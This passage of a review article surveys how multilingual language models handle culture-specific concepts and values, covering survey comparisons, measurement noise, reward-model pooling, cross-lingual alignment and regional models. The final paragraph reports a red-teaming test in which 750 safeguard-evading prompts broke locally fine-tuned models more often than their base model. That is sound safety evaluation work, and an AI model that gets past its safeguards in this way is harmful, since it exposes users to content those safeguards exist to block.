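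The models often answered that all three plates still had fruit, which people almost never did. Qwen3 Max gave this answer 54% to 84% of the time, depending on the condition. The answer makes little sense after someone has eaten the fruit on one plate. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give it as a safe fallback. These failures are so common that it is hard to tell from the other answers which language's concepts the models use.

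Wang and colleagues conclude that the models show no cultural differences and may reason in an English-oriented way even in Chinese, but their figures show differences between languages that don't match the human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the other person's viewpoint in 62% of English answers about "this" and in none of its Chinese answers, the opposite of what Chinese speakers do. Like people, GPT-5.1 was less likely to treat *nà* as far away than "that", but it hardly ever chose the near plate, which Chinese speakers chose in 44.5% of their answers.

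The argument that the models reason in an English-oriented way rests on their doing better from the participant's own point of view than from the other person's. English speakers share this tendency, but so would a model that was bad at imagining other viewpoints. The models in this test fit neither group of speakers well, and the results are better evidence that the models lose distinctions than that they use English ones.

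### Representing a distinction and using it

A model may represent a distinction and still not use it, as Harrasse and colleagues' small model did when an Arabic prompt failed to activate its features for men and women. A distinction can also affect a model's probabilities without changing the word it writes. Suppose a model is choosing between two Hindi words for a grandmother, *dadi* (father's mother) and *nani* (mother's mother). Both score 5 for meaning "grandmother", and *dadi* scores 2 more because it is more common in the training text. If the model doesn't represent the side of the family, softmax gives *dadi* about 88% of the probability. If it does represent that she is the mother's mother, and this adds 1 to the score for *nani*, the probability of *dadi* falls to about 73%. Software that always picks the most likely word will still write *dadi* every time.

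In this example, the model keeps the two grandmother concepts separate, and a researcher would find them in different places in its hidden states. Someone who saw only the finished greeting would reasonably conclude that the model had merged them. A multiple-choice question could give a third result, because the model answers with a letter, which reduces the more common word's advantage. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is much like GPT-OSS's. It can arise without an English ontology or an average of several ontologies.

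Conversely, a model that learned the right word for each phrase could write *nani* correctly but fail to use the distinction it expresses when asked which of two women is the user's mother's mother. Greetings and colour names don't test for this because they require only the right word.

No study described here measures both internal representations and outputs for the same concept in the same model. Jung and colleagues examined how models represent emotion words but not how they use them, and Mukherjee and colleagues say that their results don't show whether the differences affect a model's output. Pardasani and Singh tested only outputs, as did Wang and colleagues. Combining the two approaches would be fairly easy with an open model such as GPT-OSS. A researcher could record its middle-layer hidden states for "mother's mother" and "father's mother" in the prompts where it writes *dadiji*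 for both, then check whether patching one into the other changes what it later says about the family.

The answer would affect how a developer should fix the error. If the hidden states differ, the model already has the distinction, and a clearer prompt or some post-training might be enough to get the right word. If they don't, the model probably needs more training text written by people who make the distinction themselves.

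## Whose values the models' answers resemble

Researchers know more about whose values a model's answers resemble than about whose concepts it uses, mainly because social scientists had already asked people in dozens of countries what they value. The best-known of these surveys is the World Values Survey. Interviewers for its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, asked representative samples of adults about religion, family, politics, trust and other topics. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

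These comparisons measure values, not concept structure. Two people can agree about what a divorce is but disagree about whether it is ever justifiable.

### Comparing a model with a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. A country's answer to a question is the share of its respondents who chose each option. The model's answer is the probability it gives each option. The similarity between a model *m* and a country *c* is:

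S(m, c) = average over questions of [1 − D(Pₘ, P꜀)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of percentages. It is 0 when they are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have no answer in common. To find it, one takes the midpoint M of the two sets and calculates:

D² = H(M) − ½H(Pₘ) − ½H(P꜀)

H is entropy, which is higher when the answers are more evenly divided.

One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the midpoint is 21.3%, and the entropies of the midpoint, the model and the Americans are 0.747, 0.103 and 0.978 bits. D² is then about 0.206, D is 0.45 and the similarity is 0.55. The same calculation for two other countries gives:

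| Country | Chose a strong economy (%) | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1 | 0.22 |

The model's answers are closest to the Americans', but not very close. By the same measure, Americans and Turks have a similarity of 0.94, so on this question they resemble each other far more than either resembles the model. A model can therefore be more like Americans than like people from any other country and still give answers that would look odd coming from any national sample.

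The calculation also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "a good democracy". If Russians and Americans had somewhat different concepts of democracy, that difference would appear in the score as a difference in values.

### The early comparisons

Durmus and colleagues tested one model from Anthropic. Its pretraining text was mostly English, and the people who rated its answers during post-training were mostly North Americans. Across all the questions, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

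Asking a model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards the answers people there give, sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians and 31% of Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 countries on 262 variables from the World Values Survey, sampling 1,000 GPT responses to each question. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In the 49 countries with the necessary data, the match with GPT fell as cultural distance from the United States increased (r = −0.70). The match was at least as strongly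 related to GDP per person (r = 0.85). GPT was also an outlier on two of the main dimensions in the data, so its answers were not simply those of an average American.

Atari and colleagues included one task that comes closer to measuring concept structure. A participant sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and says which two belong together. Pairing hair with beard groups things by category, while pairing hair with shampoo groups them by how people use them. People in WEIRD societies group by category more often. GPT's answers to 20 of these triads were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The task concerns which concepts a respondent treats as close, but it measures a general preference for one kind of grouping, not the boundaries of any particular concept.

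Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) produced the most widely used picture of the results in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later extended the work to GPT-4o. They placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map with 107 countries and territories. The map condenses the answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

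All five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the researchers told it to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers evidently resembled those of Finns even though the model did not predict well what Finns would say. This is a reason not to describe a model near Finland as having learned Finnish values.

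### Models from 2025 and 2026

The early studies tested American models, so their results could have reflected where the developers worked. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. The questions came from a moral questionnaire with 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and from 19 World Values Survey items about how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment are.

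The researchers rescaled each person's and each model's ratings to average zero, so that a habit of rating everything highly would not affect the results. They then measured the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's. All the models were more similar to Americans. On the survey items, the difference in similarity averaged 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, refused to answer some survey items and are not included in that comparison.

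A few topics contributed a good deal to the result. The models and the Americans both gave their highest moral ratings to statements about care, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Leaving out those statements reduced the American lead on the moral questionnaire by about a third. On the survey, the item on homosexuality contributed most, because both the models and the Americans considered homosexuality more justifiable than Chinese participants did. Removing that item reduced the lead by about a tenth.

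Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes because the companies don't disclose their training data. They point to the amount of English online and to the possibility that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models. They also suggest that post-training a model to be harmless could raise its ratings for care. All three explanations could be true, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

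Results from other studies of Chinese models are less uniform. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 closely matched those of the United States but not China, even when the prompts were in Chinese or told the model to answer as someone from China. Prompting could bring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reasonably close to either country, so newer models are not always easier to adapt.

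However, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used debate statements instead of survey questions and found that Qwen closely matched Hofstede's description of China on every dimension. DeepSeek again looked more American, with a low score for accepting unequal power. The Qwen result differs from that of Haslett and colleagues, who found Qwen3, among other models, closer to Americans. This disagreement could come from the versions tested, the topics, or the difference between reacting to a debate statement and rating a survey item. Whatever the cause, the results are a reason not to treat "Chinese models" as one group.

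In the most recent replication of the cultural map, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave the same ten questions to twelve models and compared them with 88 countries. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the half with self-expression values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28 on that axis, GPT-4o scored 3.66, and three small versions of Qwen 2.5 scored between 1.81 and 3.38. A position in that half is a weaker result than one next to Finland, because the half also contains countries outside the West. But the average position of the ten models was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models.

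Nguyen and Ahmad included AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text, to see whether its answers would be closer to those of Arab countries. It refused to answer the question about national pride, so they couldn't place it among the countries. When they substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, AceGPT landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, far from the Middle East. They don't endorse that estimate. They also asked every question in English, which was hardly a fair test of a model meant to work in Arabic.

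Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) varied the language when they compared one multilingual model's moral judgements with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The match was again best for WEIRD countries. So models' answers have stayed close to those of Western, rich countries in most tests of models from 2025 and early 2026, including most tests of Chinese models. There is less evidence about the very largest Chinese models, and none of it shows that they divide up family, authority or fairness as Americans do.

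### What changes with the language of the prompt

If a model holds several sets of values and the prompt's language determines which one it uses, its answers to Chinese prompts should more closely resemble those of Chinese people. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported this pattern for GPT and for Baidu's ERNIE. Answers to Chinese prompts put more weight on the group and on context than answers to English prompts, which put more weight on the individual and were more analytical.

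MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes tests in which models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pictures of overlapping circles to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. In a more practical test, GPT had to recommend one of two insurance slogans. It tended to recommend the one about "your family's future" when the prompt was in Chinese and the one about "your future" when it was in English.

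Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, disputed the result. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, ERNIE 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, with 30 to 60 items in each main experiment, compared with 4 to 21 in the earlier study. The prompt's language had no consistent effect. GPT's answers changed with the language in two tasks, and most of the other models' answers changed in one or none.

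Sun and Wang's study is a useful check on Lu and colleagues' results, but not an exact replication. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They also made the models explain their answers, which might change those answers. In the task about whether people act from personality or circumstance, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. That instruction could easily hide an effect of language, because it asks for a Chinese perspective even when the prompt is in English. On the picture task, where they could use the original circles, ERNIE's answers did depend on the language.

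Changing the language of a question can also change a model's answers without making them more like those of the language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians. Vicario and colleagues likewise found that answers varied with language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. In Haslett's study, matching the language to the participants' nationality raised similarity on the survey items by only about 0.04, and matching the persona raised it by about the same amount.

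Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values better, using the World Values Survey in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. This was true of Google's Gemma models, but not of successive OpenAI models. The consistency of a model's answers predicted the match better than its language skills did, so part of what looks like poor cultural fit may be inconsistency.

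Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found a clearer effect of language, though not on values. They wrote 20 ordinary requests for advice on subjects like health, education and business that mentioned no culture, and put them to five small and medium-sized models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. They translated all the answers into English and had another model decide which of six cultures each one reflected. It usually picked the culture associated with the language of the question.

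The quality of the advice also varied by language, with answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scoring lower than answers in English, Chinese and Portuguese. A model assigned the scores, and it might have been biased against some languages. But English answers translated into Hindi still scored better than original Hindi answers translated into English, so the difference was probably real. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on factual questions about particular countries also depended on the language of the question.

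The language of a prompt changes a model's references and facts more readily than its values, which helps to explain why studies of prompt language seem to disagree. A Hindi prompt may lead a model to mention Indian schools and food while it gives much the same advice about whether to obey one's parents. A language also often covers several countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) has separate comparisons for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, but a question written in Arabic could come from any of them.

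Comparing answers in two languages also assumes that the question keeps its meaning in translation, and more data would not remove this difficulty. Abstract words can differ quite a bit from their translations in which words are close to them in meaning, so a model could answer a question about "respect for authority" differently in Chinese because the Chinese phrase covers different cases. A difference in concept structure would then be recorded as a difference in values.

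### The reliability objection

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that many of these scores reflect the test more than the model. They examined three assumptions in survey comparisons: that a model's apparent culture stays the same when the format of the questions changes, that a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. All three failed in their tests of five leading models. They also showed that a researcher could support quite different conclusions by choosing which results to report.

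Nguyen and Ahmad turned the objection into a number. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. σ_culture is the standard deviation between the average answers of different models. Suppose the three are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75 on a ten-point scale. The ratio is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, so the noise exceeds the differences the researcher hopes to find.

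The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for GPT-4o-mini. Giving the instructions in a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer for 25 of 29 rewordings, although the changes were mostly modest (the standard deviation of its answers was 1.23 on the ten-point scale).

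Even a slight change to a question's wording can affect the results. The researchers had first asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT's refusals. When they returned to the survey's own wording, which asks how important God is, the typical noise ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

The threshold is strict because adding the two kinds of noise assumes the worst case. If the two are independent, they are usually combined as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which in the example above gives 0.67 and a ratio of 0.9, just under the threshold. Nguyen and Ahmad say they chose the stricter version deliberately.

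A more important limitation is that σ_culture measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model rated the justifiability of homosexuality between 8 and 9, and the average in some country were 2, the models would differ so little that small fluctuations would push the ratio above 1, but all of them would still clearly be far from that country. A high ratio means that a researcher can't say whether Qwen is more Western than Mistral, though they may still be able to say whether both are closer to Sweden than to Jordan.

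The best reply to the objection, as far as the main finding goes, is that random noise would scatter models in all directions, but they keep landing on the same side of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad regard the Western lean as robust, at least for English prompts of this kind. Atari's comparison also used 262 variables, so its result doesn't depend on the wording of one or two items.

The objection undermines finer claims much more, such as that a model's answers resemble Danish values more than Dutch ones. It makes small effects of language or persona hard to trust unless researchers repeat them with several wordings. It also affects the disagreement about Qwen, since a different question format is enough to change a model's apparent culture.

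Refusals are a separate problem. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. These are among the questions on which countries differ most, so leaving them out removes much of what the map measures. Leaving out the models that refuse biases the sample. Nguyen and Ahmad expect the problem to grow as developers train more models to avoid contested topics.

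Even if a model's survey answers were perfectly stable, they might not reflect how it behaves in other tasks. People's responses to the World Values Survey are related to their behavior, but Tao and colleagues caution against assuming the same of models. For example, a model might rate obedience as unimportant on a ten-point scale and still write a bedtime story in which the obedient child wins.

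### How post-training pools people's preferences

Post-training usually relies on people who compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, *r*. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This formula does not include the rater's identity, so if two communities prefer different answers, the reward model has to fit both with one set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the reward model then acts like a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

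Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a job far from her ageing parents, and raters compare three replies: take the job, decide together with the family, or stay nearby. Community A, with 60% of the raters, prefers them in that order. Community B, with the other 40%, likes deciding together best, then staying, then taking the job. The raters compare each pair of replies equally often.

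| Reply | Preferred to "take the job" (%) | Preferred to "decide together" (%) | Preferred to "stay nearby" (%) | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | – | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0.00 |
| Decide together | 40 | – | 100 | 140 | 0.31 |
| Stay nearby | 40 | 0 | – | 40 | −1.24 |

The best-fitting rewards make each reply's predicted total equal its actual total, so they rank the replies in the same order as the totals. The table sets the reward for taking the job to zero because only differences between rewards matter. "Decide together" gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer taking the job and the fitted model predicts that only 42% would. Pooling preferences is therefore different from adopting the majority's choice, and here it favours a reply that everyone finds tolerable.

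The result also depends on which replies the raters see. If the developers leave out "stay nearby", "take the job" beats "decide together" by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward, even though no rater has changed their mind and "stay nearby" would not have won if it had been included.

The next stage of post-training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In a common method, the ideal result is:

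new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

β controls how close the model has to stay to its earlier version. If the three replies were equally likely before post-training and β is 0.1, "decide together" rises from 33% to about 95%. "Take the job", the favourite of most raters, falls below 5%, and "stay nearby" practically disappears. This goes further than always picking the likeliest word from a mixture, because it changes the probabilities themselves. A survey of the finished model would find almost no trace of either community's disagreement.

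The example is artificial. Real communities disagree internally, real reward models score many thousands of replies, and a reward model can account for a user's culture if the prompt mentions it. If the woman writes that she lives in Seoul, the scores may differ. Without such a clue, the reward model gives a reply the same score whatever the user's culture.

Some evidence suggests that the narrowing is real. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to concentrate their probability on fewer options than pretrained models do, which is consistent with their model's 1.35% for a strong economy. They were surprised that the amount of this training had no strong effect on which countries' opinions the model resembled most. Post-training could therefore have reduced the range of answers without moving their centre much, although Durmus and colleagues tested only one family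 of models.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after preference tuning. Tuning improved the models' abilities in several languages, including some the developers had not targeted. But it also created disparities in how well the models handled different dialects of English and matched opinions from different countries. Those models are now old, and developers have since changed their raters and methods.

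*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is the largest comparison of how much people's preferences and models' responses vary. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, and 21 leading models. They found that the people's preferences varied significantly more than the models' responses. The paper also introduced the Community Alignment dataset.

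They also found a reason why collecting more ratings may not help. Developers typically ask people to choose among replies that models wrote, and those replies tend to express similar values. A rater who would have preferred "stay nearby" can't choose it if every reply recommends independence. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the replies more varied in their dataset, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons from the five countries.

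Post-training can also affect one language more than others. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had DeepSeek and four Western models rate how acceptable various actions were. DeepSeek differed from the others mainly in Mandarin, and mainly in scenarios about institutions, such as those involving corruption. The paper's explanation is political moderation of Chinese-language content, but Chinese training text could have produced the same pattern without any moderation. The effect was also modest (0.158 on a scale from 0, no difference, to 1, no overlap), and the analysis was exploratory.

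The ratings also can't show whether DeepSeek has a different concept of corruption in Mandarin or the same concept and a different attitude towards it. Researchers could tell these apart by first asking DeepSeek which of twenty gifts to an official count as bribes, and then asking how bad each gift is.

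## Methods for sharing knowledge without losing local concepts

Developers would like a model to use what it learned from English text when a Korean speaker asks how much of the human body is water, since the answer is the same in every language. But the right emergency number depends on where the speaker lives, so they don't want the model to give the American one. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses both questions to illustrate the trade-off between these goals, and measures how large it is.

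### Alignment training

Cross-lingual alignment brings a model's representations of different languages closer together. One method takes a sentence and its translation, averages the hidden states of each at a middle layer, and trains the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log [ e^cos(h, h′) / Σ e^cos(h, h_b) ]

Here, *h* is the average hidden state for the sentence and *h*′ is the one for its translation. The sum covers the translation and the unrelated sentences in the same training batch. Suppose a Korean sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its English translation and 0.5 with each of two other English sentences. The fraction is then about 0.40 and the loss 0.91. If training raises the first similarity to 0.95 and lowers the other two to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.62.

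This loss could erase a distinction that English doesn't make. A translator might render both "my *hyeong* has arrived" (an older brother) and "my *namdongsaeng* has arrived" (a younger one) as "my brother has arrived". The loss would then pull both Korean sentences towards the same English hidden state, and nothing in it rewards keeping them apart. The distinction might survive because the method alternates this loss with ordinary training on text, which still rewards choosing the right Korean word. Han and colleagues did not test sibling terms.

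The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, and scored each alignment method on transfer and localization. Transfer is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects. Localization is the change in accuracy on BLEnD, which covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions. They removed the country's name from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer it from the language.

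Besides middle-layer alignment, they tried training on English conversations translated into the six languages with Google Translate, and steering the model towards English with a vector like the one Lim and colleagues used. The last method, cross-lingual optimization (CLO), trains the model to prefer an answer in the language of the question over the same answer in another language.

| Method | General knowledge (%) | Local questions (%) |
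|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Steering towards English | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| Translated conversations | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| CLO | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2 | 45.0 |

Every method raised the average score on general knowledge and lowered it on local questions. Middle-layer alignment gained the most on general knowledge, 2.3 points, and CLO lost the most on local questions, 3.4 points. CLO's loss was 0.7 points in Chinese but 7.2 in Arabic. The Arabic scores are harder to interpret because the questions were about Algeria, which a model could hardly guess from the language alone.

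Han and colleagues conclude that more aggressive alignment erases more local knowledge. That may be right, but they trained the model on translated conversations with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times smaller than for CLO and middle-layer alignment, which could partly explain why the translated conversations changed both scores so little. CLO also used the same translated conversations, so some of its loss of local knowledge might come from learning American answers in Korean or Arabic rather than from bringing the languages' representations together.

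Alignment can make a model's representations of translations much more similar without consistently improving its performance on tasks, according to *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which studied encoders (models that represent text but don't write it).

### Steering at different layers

Han and colleagues then tried to recover the local answers with a second steering vector. They took 100 BLEnD questions per language, each in one version that named the country and one that didn't. For each question, they subtracted the hidden state for the version without the name from the hidden state for the version with it, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's hidden state provides roughly the information that the missing country name would have.

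The local vector worked best at layer 28 of 48, and the English vector worked best at layer 20. The two vectors were also nearly perpendicular at layer 28, so adding one should barely affect the other. The researchers therefore combined them, adding the English vector at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28, and called this surgical steering. The table shows accuracy on the local questions.

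| Model | No steering (%) | Local vector only (%) | Both vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 47.6 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Translated conversations | 46.9 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| CLO | 44.3 | 51.9 | 50.9 |

Nearly all the improvement on local questions came from the local vector. Adding the English vector slightly improved general knowledge in these three models, but it lowered the CLO model's score on local questions by a point.

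With both vectors, the CLO model did better on local questions than the original model did without steering. But steering improved the original model even more, so the gap between them grew from 3.4 points to 4.5. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment permanently destroys some cultural nuance, but it shows only that one vector at one layer failed to recover it. More training, or naming the country in the question, might recover more.

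Steering also can't supply knowledge that a model never learned. It raised the original model's score by 12.9 points for South Korea but only 1.7 for Algeria. Building the steering vector also requires local questions. Han and colleagues took theirs from BLEnD itself, so part of the gain could come from fitting the vector to that benchmark's style of question. A community without such a benchmark would have to write the questions first.

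### Carrying local answers into English

A model sometimes answers a question about Korea correctly in Korean and wrongly in English. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, tried to correct this without any human labels. They had Llama 3.1 8B write questions about different cultures and answer each one several times in English and in the local language. They then compared how consistent the answers were:

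C = average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers in one language

The method treats the language with the higher *C* as more reliable. It translates the most typical answer from that language into the other language, then trains the model to criticise and correct its own weaker answer.

After this training, accuracy on English BLEnD questions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, averaged over 16 countries and regions. Soegeng and colleagues report a gain of 5.03 points, slightly less than their table implies. On questions in the local languages, average accuracy hardly changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%. Accuracy rose by 9 points for Spain, but fell from 16.6% to 13.4% for Assam and from 4.2% to 1.7% for Ethiopia. The model's scores also fell by about one point on two tests of general reasoning and knowledge.

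It isn't clear that the English gains came from local-language knowledge. The training set had only one example each about Assam and West Java, yet English accuracy rose by 4.8 points for Assam and 7.7 for West Java. It also rose for Britain and the United States. When the researchers picked the source language at random, English accuracy still improved by 2.3 points, so the training format accounts for part of the gain. Of the 5,007 cultural examples, 4,026 are listed as local-language. If that refers to the language the model was learning to answer in, as the method description suggests, most examples transferred English answers into other languages.

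Relying on consistency is also risky for languages with little text. Suppose a model gives 911 as Korea's emergency number in all five of its English answers. In Korean, it answers 119, the correct number, three times and gives a different wrong number each of the other two times. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, English scores 1 and Korean scores 0.3, because only three of the ten pairs of Korean answers match. The method would then train the model to answer 911 in Korean. A model's answers are most likely to vary in its weakest languages, which are also the ones that most need protection from consistent English mistakes.

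BLEnD tests cultural knowledge, so neither study shows what happens to concept boundaries. Global MMLU is even less informative because its questions have the same answer in every language. Han and colleagues found that on BLEnD questions, the hidden states for different languages stayed largely separate in the middle layers, even after alignment. This separation could mean the model preserved local distinctions, but the states might also differ because of wording or grammar. It would be fairly easy to repeat the experiment with sentences about older and younger brothers to check whether alignment makes their hidden states harder to tell apart.

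### More balanced and community-built data

Developers can also change what a model learns in the first place. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe a small model from the company Cohere, with 3.35 billion parameters, trained on text in 70 languages. Its developers gave languages with little text more weight than their share of the web. They did the same when building the tokenizer, where a language's weight was:

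weight = (data share × group weight) / sum of the same product over all languages

The sample used to train Tiny Aya's tokenizer weights each language by its share of the data and by its group, which is the set of languages with the same family and script. For example, if two languages supply 90% and 10% of the data and their groups have weights of 0.25 and 0.75, they make up 75% and 25% of the sample. The tokenizer splits text in scripts such as Khmer and Telugu into fewer pieces than the tokenizers of comparable models do. Tiny Aya also translated better than Google's Gemma 3 4B in 46 of 55 languages.

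An independent test gave a less favourable result. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters. It found that Tiny Aya's performance was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most text, and that it did worse than the other models on languages with less. Some skew is to be expected, because the test includes languages such as Abkhaz, which Tiny Aya's developers do not list. Covering many languages can also reduce a small model's performance. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), Cohere had earlier cut its Aya model from 101 languages to 23 because the extra languages were hurting performance.

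Balancing the number of tokens across languages doesn't ensure that the text uses local categories. Salamanca and colleagues translated much of the post-training data for their model, Tiny Aya, and had other models write answers in each language. They acknowledge that translated prompts inherit an English-centred framing, so they had models rewrite some prompts with local references. But a model can replace a baseball game with a cricket match without changing the underlying categories. Their tools also couldn't reliably separate regional varieties such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, and Tiny Aya covers no Indigenous languages of the Americas.

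Text written by members of a community is a better source for its concepts, but it is slow and expensive to produce. For *Pak3H* (2026), an Urdu benchmark, native speakers sorted the material into categories, adapted it by hand to local culture, and edited the wording using dictionaries. The benchmark was built to test models, and a training set would need to be far larger. A project short of money could concentrate on cases where the concepts of two languages differ. For example, a thousand Korean sentences in which a brother's age matters would probably teach a model more about *hyeong* than a million ordinary web pages.

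For communities with little text, this is the only one of these methods that reliably adds information. Reweighting only repeats existing pages.

### Regional models

Governments and companies in several countries have built their own models, often called sovereign models, partly hoping they will understand local culture better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table compares some regional models with a foreign model of similar size and with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

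| Questions in | Regional model | Score (%) | Foreign model of similar size (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | Mistral-123B: 67.9 | 81.7 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | Mistral-123B: 57.2 | 87.6 |
| Korean | Exaone 3 7.8B | 44.8 | Llama 3 8B: 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3 8B | 45.8 | Llama 3 8B: 47.1 | 72.7 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 8B | 61.4 | Llama 3 8B: 62.4 | 95.1 |

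GPT-4o beat the regional models in every language except Chinese, but it is probably much larger than most of them, so comparing models of similar size is fairer. HyperClovaX and Exaone learned mainly from Korean text, and each beat a foreign model of similar size, although Exaone was only 2 points ahead of China's Qwen2-7B. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are versions of Llama 3 with extra training on Thai or Nordic text, and they did no better than Llama 3 (the difference in Norwegian was about one question). A modest amount of local training on top of an English-centred model may therefore not be enough.

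The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about today's systems. Human ratings gave similar results, but only 15 people took part across all six languages. The citizenship and exam questions also test knowledge rather than concept boundaries.

Local training also made some models less safe. When Chae and colleagues tried 750 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Llama 3 8B's safeguards failed on 15.6% of them, while those of the locally trained Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 failed two to three times as often. A country that builds its own model has to pay for safety work as well as training.

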